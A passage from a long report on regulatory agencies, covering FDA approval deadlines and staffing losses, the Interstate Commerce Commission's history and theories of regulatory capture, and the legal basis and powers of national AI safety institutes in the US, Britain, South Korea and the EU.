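| Maker stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems. FDA officials replied in the same journal that some of the data were wrong and that they found no significant link using the agency's own records. Carpenter and his coauthors corrected their data and stood by the main conclusion. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

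The deadlines probably caused some harm, though the study gives only a rough idea of how much. Another possible explanation for the link is that reviewers probably take longest over drugs they have doubts about, so approvals of riskier drugs could cluster before the deadline even if everyone works carefully. But in that case the most worrying drugs should run past the deadline, and drugs approved after it did not have the same excess of problems.

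It also leaves out the benefits of speed. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval under the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Even if deadlines led to some bad approvals, patients may have gained overall.

The FDA had much less power once a drug was on the market. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after about five years of sales, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA had spent more than a year negotiating over a label warning. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the agency order safety studies and label changes after approval. Carpenter thinks reputation had contributed to the earlier weakness, since the office that approved a drug would have to admit a mistake in order to restrict it.

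### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced cuts of about 10,000 jobs, around 3,500 of them at the FDA. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA's drug center lost a net 1,093 employees in the fiscal year that ended that September, after gaining 259 the year before. BioCentury's *Quantifying the exodus at FDA* adds that 746 people left the center in the last three months of that fiscal year, while six joined.

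Senior staff left too. Peter Marks, the head of the biologics center, resigned in March 2025 after a dispute with Kennedy over vaccine safety, according to Pink Sheet. BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026) counts five directors of the drug center in 2025 and only three veterans remaining in the agency's senior ranks. One of the five, Richard Pazdur, had been at the FDA for more than 25 years and resigned in December, soon after his promotion. According to Precision Medicine Online, he said he resigned because he had been expected to go along with a decision to ask companies for one well-controlled trial instead of the traditional two.

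There are reasonable arguments for accepting one trial, and a 1997 law allows it when other evidence supports the result. But the change shows how vulnerable conceptual power is. Staff had maintained the two-trial standard for decades largely through their reading of the 1962 law, so new leaders could relax it without asking Congress.

The review system has kept working so far. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* cites an analysis of the 53 new drugs and biologics approved that year, which found that reviewers met nearly all their deadlines. Those figures leave out drugs that the FDA rejected or had not yet decided on, and reviewers had done much of the work before their colleagues left. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026).

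The commissioner's job has also been unstable. Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and in November President Trump withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination to replace him. On November 30 Kennedy made Sara Brenner acting commissioner. In April 2025 she had told vaccine staff to delay an expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 shot, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026). She also helped run a program to speed up drugs that the administration favored, and some legal experts doubted that it met the FDA's own standards. Kennedy says career staff respect her.

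Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Congress will still have to deal with the FDA soon, because the user-fee law expires on September 30, 2027. In August, the FDA published its proposed commitments for the next five years (RAPS, *PDUFA VIII*). Drug companies want quick and predictable reviews, so they have a strong interest in keeping reviewers employed.

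### How much came from Wiley

The FDA is probably the strongest case in this history against the idea that founding matters most. No one could have predicted from the 1906 act and its first enforcer, Wiley, that the agency would decide which drugs Americans can buy. The act gave it no power to approve drugs in advance, and Wiley spent his effort on preservatives. The agency got its main powers in 1938 and 1962, and its present funding system in 1992.

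Some features of Wiley's bureau lasted. It judged products by laboratory science, distrusted sellers' claims, and had allies in women's clubs who still supported the agency in 1938. These features helped the FDA use each crisis, because its staff had evidence and a proposal ready when Congress became willing to act. But scientific training was common among regulators of medicines everywhere, and Kelsey had trained in Chicago before she joined the FDA.

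The 1938 law could fairly be called a refounding of the FDA, since companies have had to prove the safety of new drugs ever since. A defender of founding effects could say the same of the 1962 law, whose consequences have also lasted. But if every law that changes an agency counts as a new founding, no agency's history could count as evidence against the theory. Explaining the FDA's changes through refoundings also gives too little credit to the reviewers of the 1950s, who changed what the agency did without a new law, a new leader or a crisis.

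## How regulators drift toward industry: the Interstate Commerce Commission

Drug companies fought many of the FDA's new powers, but by the 1930s the railroads were asking Congress to give more power to their regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Farmers and merchants had campaigned for the commission to restrain the railroads, so it became the standard example of capture by a regulated industry. Scholars disagree about whether it changed sides as it aged, served the railroads from the beginning, or started as a bargain among several groups.

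### A law with undefined terms

In the 1870s and 1880s, shippers complained that railroads charged too much where they had no competition, gave secret discounts to big customers, and often charged more for a short trip than for a long one. Some states regulated rates, but in 1886 the Supreme Court held that they could not do so for interstate trips. Congress had considered more than 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The House wanted definite rules that shippers could enforce in court, while the Senate wanted a commission. The law they passed in February 1887 included some definite rules and created a commission.

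The Interstate Commerce Act required every charge to be "reasonable and just" but did not define the phrase. It banned secret discounts and pooling, in which competing railroads agreed to divide traffic or revenue. Five commissioners, at most three from one party, could demand a company's books, investigate complaints and order a railroad to stop a practice or compensate a shipper. If the railroad refused, the commission had to ask a federal court to enforce the order.

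The act also barred railroads from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, but only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Railroads usually charged less on long routes because they had rivals there. The rule would hardly restrict them if competition counted as a difference in circumstances, but they would have to change rates across much of the country if it didn't.

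### Cooley's choice to act like a judge

President Grover Cleveland gave the commission some prestige by appointing Thomas Cooley, who became its first chairman. Cooley had been chief justice of Michigan and had written a leading book on the constitutional limits of government power. Just before his appointment, he had been running part of a bankrupt railroad for a federal court.

Southern railroads immediately asked for exemptions from the long-and-short-haul rule. The commission granted temporary relief and held hearings, and in June 1887 it announced that railroads should decide for themselves whether their circumstances were different. If a shipper complained, the commission would judge the case. Competition from boats could justify a lower long-distance rate, but competition from another railroad subject to the act rarely would.

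Cooley also declined to answer hypothetical questions. The commission ruled on actual disputes, published its reasons and followed its own precedents, gradually working out what the act's vague words meant. He hoped this would earn the courts' respect. The approach was practical, since five people could not review every railroad rate in the country, and it suited the act, which required written findings on complaints. Cooley resigned in 1891 because of poor health.

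### Defeat, revival and a change of purpose

The courts limited the commission's power. *The Marasmus of the ICC*, a 1952 article by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, lists five damaging Supreme Court decisions between 1892 and 1897. The first let witnesses refuse to testify about illegal discounts. In 1897 the Court held that the commission could reject an unreasonable rate but could not set a new one for the future, which it had been doing for ten years. The Court also held that competition between railroads could make the circumstances of two hauls dissimilar, which largely disabled the long-and-short-haul rule. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that these decisions went far to make the commission "a useless body, for all practical purposes". By 1905 the railroads had won 15 of the 16 commission cases that reached the Court.

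Congress restored the commission in stages:

- In 1906, with strong support from President Theodore Roosevelt, it let the commission set maximum rates.
- In 1910 it removed the "similar circumstances" wording from the long-and-short-haul rule and let the commission suspend rate increases until the railroads had justified them.
- In 1920, after the federal government had run the railroads during the First World War, it told the commission to set rates that would give the industry as a whole a "fair return". The commission also gained control over minimum rates.
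- In 1935 it extended regulation to trucking, and in 1940 to inland barges.

The commission was toughest on the railroads between 1906 and the First World War. It refused a general rate increase in 1911, and some historians think its severity left the industry short of money to invest. The Transportation Act of 1920 came close to refounding the commission, which had been created to keep rates down and now also had to keep railroads solvent.

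The trucking law shows how far the commission's position had shifted. Huntington quotes the commission as saying in 1932 that there was "substantially no demand" for regulation to protect shippers from truckers' prices. The demand came chiefly from railroads, which wanted minimum prices for their new competitors. The commission still supported regulation, although farm organizations, most industrial shippers and, at first, most truckers opposed it. The truckers' association began to support it after receiving assurances that a separate bureau would regulate trucking, but the commission later broke those assurances.

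### Bernstein's four stages

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory commissions tend to go through a life cycle of four stages, each with its own driving force.

During gestation, which may last twenty years or more, a group harmed by an industry campaigns for a law. Opponents force compromises that make the law vague, and it may already be out of date when it passes.

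In its youth, the commission is enthusiastic but inexperienced. It faces a well-organized industry that challenges its powers in court. Meanwhile, many of its supporters think they have won and turn to other issues, and politicians soon follow.

At maturity, the commission adjusts to its isolation. It deals with the industry every day and needs its cooperation, while the public rarely takes part. Staff come to care more about precedent and orderly procedure than about new problems. They begin to see themselves as managers responsible for the industry's health.

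In old age, the commission follows procedure for its own sake and its backlog of cases grows. Congress sees little reason to give it more money, good staff are harder to recruit, and it mainly protects existing companies. This can continue until a scandal or emergency starts a new campaign for reform.

The ICC's early court battles fit Bernstein's account of an agency's youth very well, and its later delays fit his account of old age. In 1964, for example, the Union Pacific Railroad applied to merge with the Rock Island. The commission took ten years to approve a version of the merger, and by then the Rock Island was nearly bankrupt.

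Cooley may also have contributed to these delays, because the commission kept his practice of deciding individual cases on a written record for as long as it existed. This practice is more likely to be an effect of the commission's founding than is its friendliness toward railroads, which developed later. But the statute Cooley was applying already called for hearings on complaints, and later courts and laws also required formal procedures. Another chairman might have made the commission faster, but it might still have worked much like a court.

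The middle of the cycle fits the commission less well. The commission was most powerful and independent when it was about 20 to 30 years old, and farmers, shippers and the president were again actively supporting it. It then turned toward the railroads soon after Congress changed its instructions. Neither event could probably have been predicted from the commission's age alone.

### Aging staff or aging allies

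Anthony Downs, who predicted that older bureaus are safer, looked for the causes of aging mainly inside the organization. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), he argued that a new bureau attracts zealots, who care about its purpose, and climbers, who want quick promotion. Once growth slows, there are fewer promotions, so climbers leave or give up. A large group of officials hired at the same time grows older together, and more of them become conservers, who mainly want to keep what they have. The bureau also accumulates rules, which make its work more predictable but harder to change.

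Downs's process doesn't require an industry to influence anyone, so it could make an agency rigid without making it friendly to business. It also suggests a remedy that Bernstein's theory does not. Rapid growth would bring in new zealots and climbers even if the agency's political supporters stayed the same.

Huntington blamed the commission's troubles on its choice of allies. He argued that an agency needs more political support than opposition and has to find new supporters when the old ones weaken. When farm groups lost strength after the First World War, the commission sensibly turned to the railroads, which defended its independence, praised it lavishly and helped it gain authority over their competitors. But when railroads declined and trucks, private carriers and airlines grew, the commission failed to make a similar shift. Huntington called the result "marasmus", a medical term for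 gradual wasting.

His evidence included a fall in the commission's staff from about 2,280 in fiscal 1947 to 2,160 in 1950. The Supreme Court also upheld the commission in only 74% of cases between 1946 and 1950, down from about 93% between 1936 and 1940. These figures suggest that the commission lost standing, although courts might also overrule an agency more often because the judges or the cases have changed.

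Huntington also credited railroad lobbying with blocking a plan to strengthen the commission's chairman in 1950, when the president was reorganizing other commissions. The Senate rejected the plan by 66 votes to 13. But according to one of Huntington's own footnotes, the Senate rejected a similar plan for the Federal Communications Commission the same day, which railroad lobbying can't easily explain. Eleven senators voted to protect only the ICC, so lobbying probably made some difference.

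Huntington wanted Congress to end the commission's independence. *The ICC Re-Examined*, his later exchange with a critic, describes the proposal as moving the commission's regulatory work into the Commerce Department, under the Secretary's general policy guidance. A department has more kinds of supporters, so it might be harder for one industry to dominate, but a department that exists to promote business may not be much stricter. Congress never adopted the proposal, and the commission, which had seemed to be wasting away, lasted another 43 years after his original article.

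### Who wanted regulation in the first place?

Bernstein and Huntington assumed that farmers and shippers had won a real victory in 1887. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that railroads had wanted federal regulation themselves. Their private agreements kept collapsing because members secretly cut prices, and a federal agency might keep prices stable. The economist George Stigler generalized the argument in 1971. In his theory, an industry usually acquires regulation and designs it for its own benefit, because each company has a lot at stake while consumers have too little to organize over.

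There is some evidence that railroads shaped the 1887 law that created the commission. Sage American History's *The Sherman Anti-Trust Act* states that the Senate would not have passed the law without the acquiescence of railroad owners, some of whom hoped it would end ruinous competition. In the 1890s Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, predicted that the commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". But the owners' acquiescence does not show that they wrote the law. It banned pooling, which many railroads wanted Congress to make legal and enforceable, and it gave the commission no power to stop a price war.

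In a 1989 article, Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast argued that no single group had designed the act. They paid particular attention to the long-and-short-haul rule, which could benefit railroads and short-distance shippers at the expense of long-distance shippers. In a made-up example, a railroad carries 100 carloads a month to a distant city for $20 each, because it has competitors there, and 100 to a small town on the way for $30 each. It earns $5,000. If the rule makes all competing railroads charge the same for both trips, and they settle on $26, the railroad earns $5,200, ignoring any lost traffic. Shippers in the small town save $4 a carload, and those in the city pay $6 more.

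Foster and Warren (2024), in *From classical to progressive liberalism*, describe another possible bargain, between farmers and educated urban reformers. The reformers also disliked the power of big business, but they feared that regulating it would strengthen radical movements. Expert commissions reassured them because people like themselves would staff them and advise Congress. Supporters of a railroad commission argued in the 1880s that "honest, intelligent" commissioners would make radical laws less likely. But the theory may explain later agencies better than the ICC, since Foster and Warren date the reformers' broader shift toward regulation to the 1890s, after the commission had begun.

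The three main accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Who gains at the founding | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Groups the industry has harmed | Policy shifts toward the industry as public support fades |
| Kolko and Stigler | The industry | The industry keeps its benefits and defends the agency |
| Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast | Several groups, at the expense of others | Policy changes when the balance between the groups changes |

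*A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast 1978) points out a flaw in much of the evidence for the second account. Stigler cited the commission's treatment of truckers in the 1920s and 1930s as evidence that it served the railroads. But Bernstein would have predicted the same of a commission already more than thirty years old. To tell the theories apart, researchers have to track who benefits over an agency's whole life.

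The third account best fits the ICC's whole history. The railroads fought the commission before the First World War, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had designed it for themselves. The commission's revival in 1906 doesn't fit a steady decline. After 1920 the railroads did well politically but didn't always get what they wanted. When the Southern Railway tried to cut its grain rates by about 60% in 1961, barge operators and other competitors objected, and the dispute lasted until 1965. A commission that simply obeyed the railroads would have allowed the cut. The ICC seems instead to have protected each group it regulated from the others, at the public's expense.

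Some of this may not have been capture. When the commission tried to raise railroads' earnings in the 1920s, it was following the 1920 act. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reviews a book edited by Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, whose definition covers regulation "in law or application", so a statute can itself be captured. But the definition also requires that the industry deliberately turned policy away from the public interest. That is fairly easy to show for the trucking law but harder for the 1920 act, because shippers also suffered when railroads could not afford to maintain their tracks.

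### Testing the life cycle

In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner calls "capture" a poor term and asks why an industry strong enough to take over a hostile agency would have been too weak to prevent its creation. Bernstein could reply that the industry's opponents stopped paying attention, so the industry could take over without getting stronger. In that case, the cause of capture is the public's loss of interest, and an agency's age matters only because interest usually fades with time.

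*Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978), the best-known direct test, studied eight regulatory agencies over their entire lifetimes. It found that agencies did not necessarily lose political support, become more captured or grow more rigid as they aged. Eight agencies are too few to rule out a modest tendency, but the result is strong evidence against the idea that all regulators go through a fixed sequence.

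Weingast also used budgets as a test. Unorganized consumers rarely supply studies, so an agency needs research money to help them. Congress can therefore be expected to provide that money when voters care about the issue and cut it when they stop caring. Weingast looked for this pattern in five areas of regulation, not including railroads. The results were tentative, but in four areas they fitted a theory of political cycles better than Bernstein's or Stigler's theory. In the political-cycle theory, a captured agency can revive when a mass movement returns. None of the theories explained the budget of the FDA, the fifth case, well.

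A state-level study found more support for the idea of capture. In *The Behavior of Regulatory Commissions*, Zellner (1974) tested several theories on decades of data from Virginia's State Corporation Commission, which was set up to regulate railroads after an earlier body had proved nearly powerless. He had reservations about all of them, but Stigler's theory was one of the two that fitted best. More recently, Moss and Carpenter concluded that compelling evidence no longer supports the older and more extreme claims of capture, and that capture is usually a matter of degree.

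### Why rules may tighten with age

Economists have also asked what could cause an agency's life cycle if everyone involved acted strategically and nobody got tired. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort 1999) attributes capture to repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group.

In rough outline, the model assumes that Congress can't observe a company's true costs but that its agency sometimes can. A company with low costs would like the agency to hide the evidence so that the company can charge more. No court would enforce such a deal, so each side has to trust the other to return favors. Trust is limited at first, which makes collusion difficult, so Congress can safely give a new agency a lot of discretion. As the two sides keep dealing with each other, favors become easier to exchange. Congress expects this, so it tightens the rules and relies less on the agency's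 judgment.

An older agency may therefore look rigid because Congress is protecting itself against capture, though Bernstein and Downs saw much the same rigidity as a symptom of decline. The outcome also depends on how patient each side is and what it knows. For instance, officials who expect to leave soon have less reason to do a favor that a company will repay years later, unless it repays them with a job. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) finds that restrictions on such jobs usually work better if they depend on what the official reported than if they apply to everyone.

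In a related model, Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2003) conclude that an agency's independence makes capture harder to deter but also makes policy steadier when governments change. These results are theoretical and would be hard to test on the ICC, because both sides hide the favors that matter most in the models.

### The regulators who gave up their power

Under all three accounts of capture, the trucking industry had good reason to feel safe around 1977. The ICC limited entry to the business and let truckers agree on prices. This protection was so valuable that trucking companies bought and sold operating permits for large sums. It also appears to have raised customers' rates substantially. When courts ruled in the 1950s that trucks carrying fresh and frozen poultry were exempt from regulation, rates for that traffic fell by about a third.

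The commission then began to dismantle the system. Its chairman, Daniel O'Neal, made it easier for new companies to enter the market, and by 1979 the commission was granting nearly all applications. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter appointed a new chairman, Darius Gaskins, an economist who favored deregulation. Congress passed laws that year loosening control of trucking and railroads. The main truckers' association and the Teamsters union had fought the trucking law hard.

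Much the same had already happened to airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn, who became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, encouraged lower fares and new competition and supported the 1978 law that led to the board's closure.

Bernstein's theory has particular trouble explaining these cases, because it predicts that an old agency will cling to its procedures and protect its industry. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk gave much of the credit for deregulation to economists' arguments and to politicians who saw that attacking regulation could be popular when inflation was high. Presidents could also change a commission's direction by appointing a few people. Longtime staff couldn't stop the reforms, though this doesn't show that they had secretly been waiting for them.

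A defender of Stigler could argue that regulation ended when it stopped being profitable for the industry, which explains the railroads fairly well but not trucking. Many railroads were losing money or bankrupt in the 1970s and wanted freedom to set their own prices. Trucking companies were still profiting from their permits, which lost most of their value when regulation ended.

The commission kept shrinking after 1980, and Congress abolished it at the end of 1995. Three of its commissioners became the first members of its successor, the Surface Transportation Board.

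## The legal basis and mandates of national AI safety institutes

Most national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, began without a detailed statute or the power to order a company to stop a practice. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, began with both. The first two institutes date from November 2023, when the British and American executives each set one up inside an existing department without a new law. Both have since changed their names and come under different officials, and neither can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

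### How the US center began

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute was meant to help carry out an executive order on AI President Joe Biden had signed the month before. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, but the institute stayed open because it relied on powers that the department and NIST already had. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, for example, had directed NIST to study how to measure AI systems and to support voluntary standards for them.

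Like the FBI, the institute has no founding statute, but Congress funds it, appropriating up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On September 29, 2026, Trump issued an order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently because of that order. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, the order did not change legal definitions. Some agencies still use the old term, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

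NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with companies and leads unclassified evaluations of their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and checks them for hidden malicious behavior.

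The center must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A center that has to defend US companies abroad may find it awkward to publish bad news about their products. Nixon gave a similar reason for making the EPA a separate agency.

### Testing without authority

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test a model before release only if the company agrees. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section about these agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

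The administration has also given important parts of the work to other agencies. In the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump said his administration would "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order set up a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as advanced enough. The center still helps test them.

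Events in 2026 showed how little influence the center had. The Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its evaluations had little effect on the decision. Senior White House staff, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders had much more influence.

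In June the administration also stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. CAISI still released one assessment dated July 8. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at its release. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from about six months earlier. The center also continues to publish general guidance. In November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. So the restriction seems to apply mainly to findings about particular models, and the known exception concerns a foreign competitor.

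### Moving closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes an October plan to move three senior officials from the center. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal, according to its report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Neither story describes an order that legally transfers the center.

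Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others think that working near the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the center's leaders should be closer to where AI decisions are made, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The center's experience with Anthropic's models somewhat supports the second view, because its distance from the White House had not made anyone listen to it. Kratsios and Cairncross may use the center's results more if they receive them directly. But this access depends on a few people who could leave or lose interest, and there is no sign yet that it has brought the center more money.

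The center never had much legal independence, though the fear of lost independence is reasonable. ABC News calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but no statute gives its director a fixed term or protects its findings, and the White House had already removed a director in April. Its independence was mostly a custom of leaving technical staff alone. An unfavorable report from the center on a leading American model would be good evidence that the custom had survived, but the publishing halt makes such evidence hard to get.

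### What two bills would change

Two proposals in Congress would give the center a statute: the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) and the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a much broader draft by the Republican Obernolte and the Democrat Trahan (2026).

| | Center in late 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act (June text) | Great American AI Act (June draft) |
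|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Department's existing powers | Statute that expires after five years | Statute that expires after three years |
| Location | NIST, with informal White House direction | NIST | Commerce Department |
| Money per year | Up to $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026 | $20 million authorized | $100 million authorized, plus fees |
| Publication | Mostly halted for model assessments | Director may publish assessments | Center must publish summaries of audit findings |
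| Power over companies | None | None | Licenses their auditors and refers cases to the Attorney General |

The amounts in the bills are authorizations, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would mostly write the center's current work into law. It would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and guarantee the center a place in White House discussions of AI policy. The center could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary.

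Transformer argues that a statute would help protect the center from political influence. The June text would protect the center's existence more than its conduct. During those five years, a president could no longer close the center alone, just as Nixon found he could not close the antipoverty office alone. But the bill sets no fixed term for the director and doesn't limit the reasons for removal. It also makes publication optional, so it would not have prevented the halt in June. Of the five protective features that Lewis studied, the center would gain only creation by statute.

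The bill also contains the kind of procedures that McCubbins and colleagues describe. The director must consult AI developers, the only outside group the text names at that step, before publishing standards. Information from a company stays secret unless the company agrees to release it, and no government may use it to regulate the activity it concerns. Moe might see these limits as the work of companies that fear a future regulator. They also have a simpler purpose, since companies that take part voluntarily would probably share less if the information could be used against them.

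The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, a week after its introduction. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the limit on experts. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists no action after the committee vote. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

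The Great American AI Act would change the center's job much more. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They would also need an audit by a private organization licensed by the center. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations of the rules on plans and reporting could cost up to $1 million a day.

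Obernolte and Trahan's draft would also let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers, much as the FDA charges drug companies. The fees could protect the center from small appropriations, but they would make it depend partly on the industry it oversees. The draft would have the center refer problems to the Attorney General but would bar governments from using information that companies share with the center to regulate those companies, so it is unclear how the center could use what it learns.

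Nobody had introduced this draft as a bill by July. According to Transformer, it had lost most Democratic support because of a provision overriding state AI laws, though its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth.

### Britain's institute

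The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute after hosting an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November. The institute was the first government body of its kind, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

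Accounts of this change differ. The OECD says it broadened the institute's mandate and dates it to January. The government's announcement describes a clearer focus, and Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Much of the change was probably in how ministers presented the institute, though the announcement ruled out some subjects and added a new team.

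Kyle's technology department was responsible for the AI Security Institute in 2025, but the government's website now lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across departments. The institute is therefore a unit of a ministerial department, not a separate public body with its own legal powers. British ministers can move such a unit without a new act of Parliament, just as US presidents could once move existing units with a reorganization plan.

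Britain has also brought its institute closer to the center of government, but that institute has much more money than the American one. Estimates of the gap vary because they count American funding differently. ABC News uses the $10 million appropriation and puts the US budget at about an eighth of Britain's. Transformer adds a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, for a US total of about $15 million a year, and says Britain has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

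Transformer also reports that Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff as the American center. OpenAI's published safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This suggests that an institute can be useful without a statute or regulatory powers if it has enough skilled staff and companies cooperate. The American center may also have found problems and reported them privately.

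### South Korea, the European Union and others

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and gave it a legal basis afterwards. The legislature passed the AI Basic Act that December, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an introduction to an English translation, highlights the act's provision for a safety research institute. Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the institute's job as studying and analyzing AI risks and cooperating with others on safety.

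The act also requires safety measures for systems above a certain level of computing power, but the science ministry is responsible for the rules. The ministry has suspended fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is only about $20,000. The act gives the Korean institute more legal security than the American or British one has, but it hasn't made the institute a powerful regulator.

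The European Union's AI Office has enforcement powers. The European Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024, a few months before the EU's AI Act became law. The act puts the Commission in charge of general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office carries out much of this supervision. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it from the European market. Fines for the makers of these models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The makers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

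| Body | Start | Legal basis | Parent body | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISSI | 2023 | Existing powers of the Commerce Department | NIST | Voluntary testing and guidance |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Ministerial decision | Cabinet Office | Voluntary testing and research |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | 2024 | AI Basic Act, after its founding | State-funded research institute | Research and testing |
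| EU AI Office | 2024 | Commission decision, then the AI Act | European Commission | Evaluation and enforcement |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Government decision | Information technology agency | Testing methods and guidance |

Other countries have mostly followed the British and American pattern. Canada put its institute in its industry department, and Singapore gave the job to an existing university research center. Their network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST, it has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

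None of these bodies began with a long legislative fight like the one behind the ICC. Korea's institute and the EU office are closer to the FDA's drug reviewers, who were doing part of their job before legislators endorsed it. The American and British bodies still lack that endorsement, which may matter because US agencies created by order have tended to close sooner than those created by law. The US center will turn five in late 2028, and federal agencies are most likely to close at about that age.

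### Testing is not gatekeeping

People who want an "FDA for AI" usually mean that a company should need government approval before releasing an advanced model. Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under approval regulation, as they define it, the developer must carry out certain minimum experiments, and the government decides whether to license the product based at least partly on the results.

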